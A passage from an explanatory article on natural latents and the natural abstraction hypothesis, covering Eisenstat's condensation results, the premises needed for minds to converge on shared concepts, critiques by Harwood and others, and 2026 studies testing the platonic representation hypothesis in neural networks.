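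With more observables, a perfect condensation can exist where no natural latent in the strong sense does, as in the three-card example. But the correspondence theorem assumes that Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation. *Elementary condensation* summarises Eisenstat's result as a claim that any two agents who carve up the data "well enough" will agree on its concepts, but some data may not allow anyone to carve it up that well.

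Eisenstat's approximate theorem resembles the inequality for mediators and redunds. It compares any two sets of latents and bounds the uncertainty about some of Alice's latents given a chosen collection of Bob's. The bound adds up the uncertainty about Alice's latents that remains given certain groups of observables, and the amount by which Bob's latents depart from the required network. Adding some neighbouring latents to the collection can recover information that has leaked out of the expected bundle. The inequality holds even without a good condensation, but the bound may then be too large to be useful.

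In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks for conditions weak enough for interesting systems to meet but strong enough to imply some uniqueness. His main proposal, *almost perfect condensation*, allows latents that become clear only from several observables together. In his example, which he calls somewhat artificial, the latents are the biases of many dice, and each observable is the sum of two rolls from different dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums together reveal the biases. If the latents' sets are also sufficiently different from one another, Alice's and Bob's latents should match one-to-one. If they are not, a small number of Bob's latents should still determine each of Alice's. Eisenstat says that such theorems are provable, but he gives no full statement or proof.

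*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* connects this proposal to the original scores. The gap between a score and its minimum is the sum of two non-negative parts. One is the uncertainty about the relevant latents given the group of observables, and the other is the latents' departure from the required network. Small gaps therefore imply two of Eisenstat's three conditions. The third is a separate limit on the number of latents. The converse needs a stronger assumption about how easily the observables reveal the latents.

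Some systems have structure at every scale, which makes a one-to-one match between two agents' latents unlikely. *Research directions in condensation* gives the example of a random walk that moves one step up or down at a time. An agent can use the walk's position at some cut point as a top-level latent, because the parts of the walk before and after that point are independent given the position. The agent can then cut each part again, and so on. If Alice cuts a 1,024-step walk at step 500 and Bob cuts it at step 512, knowing the position at Bob's cut reduces the uncertainty about the position at Alice's from about 5.5 bits to 2.8. Also knowing the position at Bob's lower-level cut at step 496 reduces it to about 1.8 bits, and further nearby cuts reduce it more.

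Eisenstat suggests that the right theorem for such systems might match each of Alice's latents to a few of Bob's instead of to one. He would also like to apply such a theorem to the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, near its critical temperature. There, regions of aligned atoms contain smaller regions that point the other way, which contain still smaller ones. Physicists describe such systems by averaging over larger and larger blocks of atoms. Eisenstat leaves open how closely two such descriptions must agree if they use different blocks.

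## How much of the convergence claim depends on existence

The theorems apply to two agents with particular models, while the convergence claim is about minds in general. An argument from one to the other needs five premises:

1. The agents make the same predictions about some part of the world.
2. They divide that part of the world into the same observables.
3. Each agent's latents account for the dependence between those observables.
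4. A natural latent with small errors exists over those observables.
5. Trained or evolved minds represent that natural latent in a form they can use.

If the first four hold, the theorems prove that each agent's latents determine the natural latent with little error. The argument still needs the last one, because a mind can contain information without having the corresponding concept. Someone who memorises both cards in the card example has all the information in S, even if she never notices that the cards share a coin toss.

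The first three premises are assumptions. Natural latents provably exist for some distributions and don't exist for others, and nobody knows how common each kind of distribution is in everyday life. It is also an open question whether minds represent natural latents, though an informal argument and some indirect evidence support the idea.

### Agreement on predictions

Alice and Bob can disagree about everything except the chosen observables. They must agree closely on those, because tiny differences between their predictions can give them completely different natural latents. Experiments can help them resolve such differences, but only if the disputed cases are common enough to observe or easy enough to produce.

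Alfred Harwood, who later helped find the flaw in the 2025 proof, argued in 2024 that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. In one of his examples, two systems explore the same world with the same goals, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the system with the colour camera forms a concept of blue. Harwood expects defenders of the hypothesis to dismiss this case, and concludes that they are assuming, without saying so, that the minds have similar senses.

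A reader replied that general intelligence can work around such limits. Deafblind people have learned to understand speech by touch, and physicists study things that no human can sense directly. A black-and-white camera could measure colour through a set of filters. Until the second system uses some such method, the two systems don't share the observables that "blue" depends on, so the theorems don't apply to that concept. They can still apply to shape and brightness.

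Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, makes a similar distinction. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works, such as "easy to understand".

### Division into the same observables

Two agents can agree on every prediction and still divide the world into different variables. The 2023 critique of Wentworth's research programme gives the example of two particles that are always on the same side of the origin. Their positions share information, but their centre of mass and their separation may share none.

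Suppose both particles are near +10 or both are near −10, with equal probability, and each position has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the observables are the two positions, then which side of zero the particles are on is an almost perfect natural latent with one bit of information. If the observables are instead the centre of mass and the separation, which are exactly independent, the only natural latent is a constant. An agent who uses the second description can still work out the side from the centre of mass, but the definition of a natural latent gives her no reason to single it out.

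Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world, because causes act locally. An agent's senses don't normally mix the states of five distant patches of space into one variable, and changing the description within a single patch makes no difference. One critic answered that physicists often use centres of mass, and that many overlapping local changes can add up to a global one. For two distant chunks of gas, the division seems obvious, and the temperature would still be the latent if the boundaries moved a little. But nobody has a general method for finding the right observables in a system.

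### Latents that mediate

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob both use mediators. Real minds are less thorough and ignore most of the correlations around them.

Bob's mediation error adds to the upper limit on his uncertainty about the natural latent, so a small error weakens the guarantee only slightly, while a large one can eliminate it. If Bob never connects the two cards, his mediation error is 1 bit. S contains only 1 bit, so the theorem is consistent with him knowing nothing about it.

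### Reasons to expect natural latents in everyday life

Wentworth and Lorell write that a natural latent "does not always exist, whether exact or approximate". The corrupted file and the random point on a random line are examples without one. The convergence claim therefore depends on whether trees, cats and gears have natural latents, as a gas does.

Physics gives one reason for optimism that natural latents exist. Distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few large-scale quantities, because noise washes out the rest. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but the position of each hair makes no difference the mouse could predict. Any small patch of a rotating gear shows how fast the gear is turning, while the exact velocity of one atom leaves no trace in a distant patch. If most of what distant parts share is like the speed of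 the gear, good natural latents should be common.

Wentworth's early support for this idea was the Telephone Theorem, which concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like a message passed from person to person. Information about the first variable can never increase along the chain, so it eventually levels off. After that, the remaining information passes from one variable to the next with almost no loss.

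Distance makes it easier for a natural latent to exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the latent contains any information. Suppose someone copies a file of 1,000 random bits, then copies the copy, and so on, with 11% of the bits flipped each time. The original shares about 500 bits with the first copy, but the two have no good natural latent. It shares about 5 bits with the tenth copy and less than a thousandth of a bit with the thirtieth. A constant is therefore an excellent natural latent for the original and the thirtieth copy, but it contains no information.

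The 2023 critique similarly objects that a theorem about infinitely long chains is of little use for understanding everyday concepts, which apply at intermediate distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away, but that information is lost in another galaxy. The critique also points out that the theorem doesn't show that the surviving information is small enough to serve as a useful summary. Wentworth agreed on both points. He said intuitions from physics had led him to treat perfectly transmitted information as if it were always simple, which was arguably false in general. The later theorems about natural latents cover finite systems, but they assume that a natural latent exists.

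Language gives another reason for optimism. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings nearly all the way before they hear the word. A rough count supports this. A set of 1,000 objects has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and each is a possible category. When a parent says whether an object belongs to the category, the child gains at most one bit, so five answers can single out one category from at most 32. The child must therefore start with a very short list of likely categories, and the parent's category must be on it.

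This is strong evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence about where those concepts come from. The world may supply them through natural latents, or people may share them because they inherit preferences for certain kinds of category. According to the 2023 critique, similarities between human minds provide little evidence about other kinds of minds.

Some ordinary concepts also lack an obvious pair of observables. A reader of the critique asked where the number three would be if the objects on a floor were a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water. Examining any one of these objects would not show that there are three. The number can still be a natural latent over other observables. If two shepherds each tally the same flock, the number of sheep can be read from either tally, and the tallies may have nothing else in common. A claim that a concept corresponds to a natural latent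 therefore needs to include the observables over which it is natural.

Even a perfect natural latent may not separate into familiar concepts. Two patches of a gear each reveal its speed and temperature, so their natural latent is the pair of quantities. Alice might store the speed and the temperature, while Bob stores their product and their ratio. They use different concepts, even though each can work out the other's numbers. This matters because the natural abstraction hypothesis also holds that minds use a roughly discrete set of concepts, without a continuous range of mixtures like Bob's. Other observables can help separate the quantities. If the gear's fixed housing has the same temperature as the gear, a patch of gear and a patch of housing share the temperature but not the speed. An agent who has to explain both pairs of patches has a reason to store temperature separately.

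### Where no natural latent exists

Without a natural latent, Alice has no guarantee that covers every mediator Bob might use, but the actual Bob may still share her concepts.

If X₁ always comes first in the symmetric binary pair with 11% noise, and Alice and Bob both build models that run forwards in time, both will use X₁ as their latent. Their latents match only because they share the habit of modelling forwards in time.

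Limited capacity can have the same effect, since two minds with room for the same small number of variables may well discard the same details. Shared training data can too, because systems that learn from the same examples inherit the same gaps and emphases. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) note in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that earlier research attributes the similarities between neural networks to shared data, scale and training objectives.

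So the absence of a natural latent removes one reason to expect convergence, but it doesn't show that minds will diverge. It also affects which other minds are likely to share any agreement. If Alice and Bob agree because of a natural latent, the same information should be available to any mind that satisfies the other premises, however alien it is. If they agree because they both think forwards in time, a mind without that habit may not agree with them. Even when a natural latent exists, two minds can differ in everything else they represent.

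### Whether minds would use the natural latents that exist

The informal argument for this premise is based on limited bandwidth. Wentworth accepts that other ways to model the world are possible, but he expects them to require far more resources. For example, a mind could simulate everything at the quantum level, but it might need exponentially more computing power or data. He therefore expects nearly all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions in practice.

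No theorem yet connects this argument to how minds learn. A reader of the 2023 critique made this complaint and suggested studying which abstractions a system can learn with a realistic amount of data and computation. The critics also raised the problem of encoding. A good cipher scrambles a message without destroying any information. In information-theoretic terms the scrambled version determines the original, but nobody without the key can read it. The translation theorems likewise guarantee that Bob's latents determine Alice's, even if calculating them would take him longer than the age of the universe. Wentworth agreed completely with this objection and said he was working on it.

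Harwood's main objection is that minds form the concepts that suit their goals. He imagines a game in which a player moves around a grid of 36 black or white pixels and changes their colours. Two systems see the grid in the same way and differ only in their goals. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and the other for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the middle. If both have to keep their programs short, he expects the first to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to develop "edge" and "middle".

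But if the starting colours are independent coin tosses, the only natural latent over the pixels is a constant. The game therefore shows that goals can produce concepts where the environment has no nontrivial natural latents. This is compatible with the theorems, and it doesn't show that minds would ignore a nontrivial natural latent if one existed.

Another reader replied that if both systems played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. To make this precise, suppose instead that one of the two systems, picked at random, plays alone and leaves a perfect board. Either half of the board alone reveals which system played, and once that is known, the halves are independent. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent. Any observer that can fully explain how the two halves are related must have this information, whatever its goals.

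An agent with no interest in finished boards would still have no reason to explain them. Harwood makes this point with honeybees, which dance to signal where nectar is. People can learn what the dances mean, but researchers who particularly wanted to know had to study them for years. Harwood argues that the hypothesis holds only for minds with similar senses, environments, limitations and goals, which brings it close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts. One reply is that very different long-term goals often depend on the same few features of the environment, so agents that pursue them need many of the same concepts. Harwood sees a promising compromise in measuring how much two agents' goals must differ before their concepts differ substantially, but he had found no work that did this.

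The convergence claim is also hard to test because it concerns "a wide range" of minds. A reader of the 2023 critique complained that when two systems don't share a concept, a defender can always say the hypothesis covers only most systems. But a defender who replied to Harwood said he would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if different AI systems didn't converge in how they represent the world.

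### Tests on neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell think a large degree of convergence is normal in practice. Besides language, they cite the concepts that researchers can recognise inside neural networks, and engineers' ability to graft parts of one network onto another or merge two networks. The 2023 critique found the evidence on networks more mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal parts, but separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. In a study of a mathematical task, networks with the same design learned different representations even when they saw the data in the same order.

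In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. As part of their evidence, they gave pictures to vision models and the accompanying texts to language models, and found that more capable models arranged the pictures and the texts in more similar ways.

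Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 1,024 pairs of pictures and texts and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They identified two ways larger models can seem more alike by chance. Models with more numbers in each representation score higher on some similarity measures even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers can also compare more pairs of layers when models have more layers, and they usually report only the best match.

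To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pictures so that each was paired with the wrong text, then found the best match between layers again. They repeated this many times and gave a real match credit only for the amount by which it exceeded a threshold that about 95% of the shuffled matches did not exceed.

The correction greatly weakened one kind of evidence. Linear CKA, a standard measure that compares all the items' similarities at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. Another measure counts, for each item, how many of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

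*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the idea that the agreement is only local. The paper used the same benchmark and connected all 1,024 items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins them all. It then counted how many of the 1,023 links appeared in both models' trees. This score also generally rose with model size, and across the 204 pairings it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score.

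That correlation is less striking than it looks, because the two scores partly measure the same thing. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

You and colleagues also tested distances by giving a shared link less credit when the two models disagreed about its length. At one setting, a 10% disagreement cut the credit to 39%, and the nearest-neighbour and tree scores fell to 39% and 35% of their original values. At a setting ten times stricter, both scores fell to about 6%. These results are roughly what one would expect if the lengths differed by 17% on average, with small disagreements more common than large ones. Stricter settings always lower the scores, but they also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more. So the models increasingly agree about which items are related, but the evidence that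 they are converging on exact distances is much weaker.

The main tests in both papers used the language-model families BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, which date from 2023 or earlier. These tests therefore don't show whether the trend continues in the far more capable models of 2026.

### Similar representations and natural latents

These results have some bearing on the existence premise. A picture and its text can serve as two observables. The vision model receives only the picture and the language model only the text, so if their representations match, some of the same information must be recoverable from either observable. That is evidence of approximate redundancy. All 204 pairings scored above chance, including those with vision models trained on images without captions or labels.

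A natural latent must also mediate, which here means explaining all the dependence between pictures and texts, and neither paper tests whether the shared structure does this. Redundancy alone can produce strong agreement, as with the medians of Carol's two batches of flips.

Two networks could also match without any natural latent. If both have the same design and training, they may both store the original version of a corrupted file, just as Alice and Bob both chose X₁. The networks in these tests all share a basic design, the transformer, and learn from pictures that people chose to take and texts that people chose to write. More capable models may agree more because the world contains natural latents, or because they are better at absorbing the same human choices.

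Low similarity wouldn't rule out a natural latent either. Suppose two networks both represent S, but each also represents a lot of private detail on a much larger scale. The private detail then determines which items are close together, so items may have few of the same neighbours in the two networks even though both represent S.

A more direct test would compare networks of different designs on two kinds of artificial data. One kind would have a known natural latent. In the other, the parts would share just as much information but have no good natural latent, like a file and its corrupted copy. If natural latents are an important cause of convergence, the networks should agree much more on the first kind. If they agreed equally well on both, how the networks learn would be a more likely explanation.
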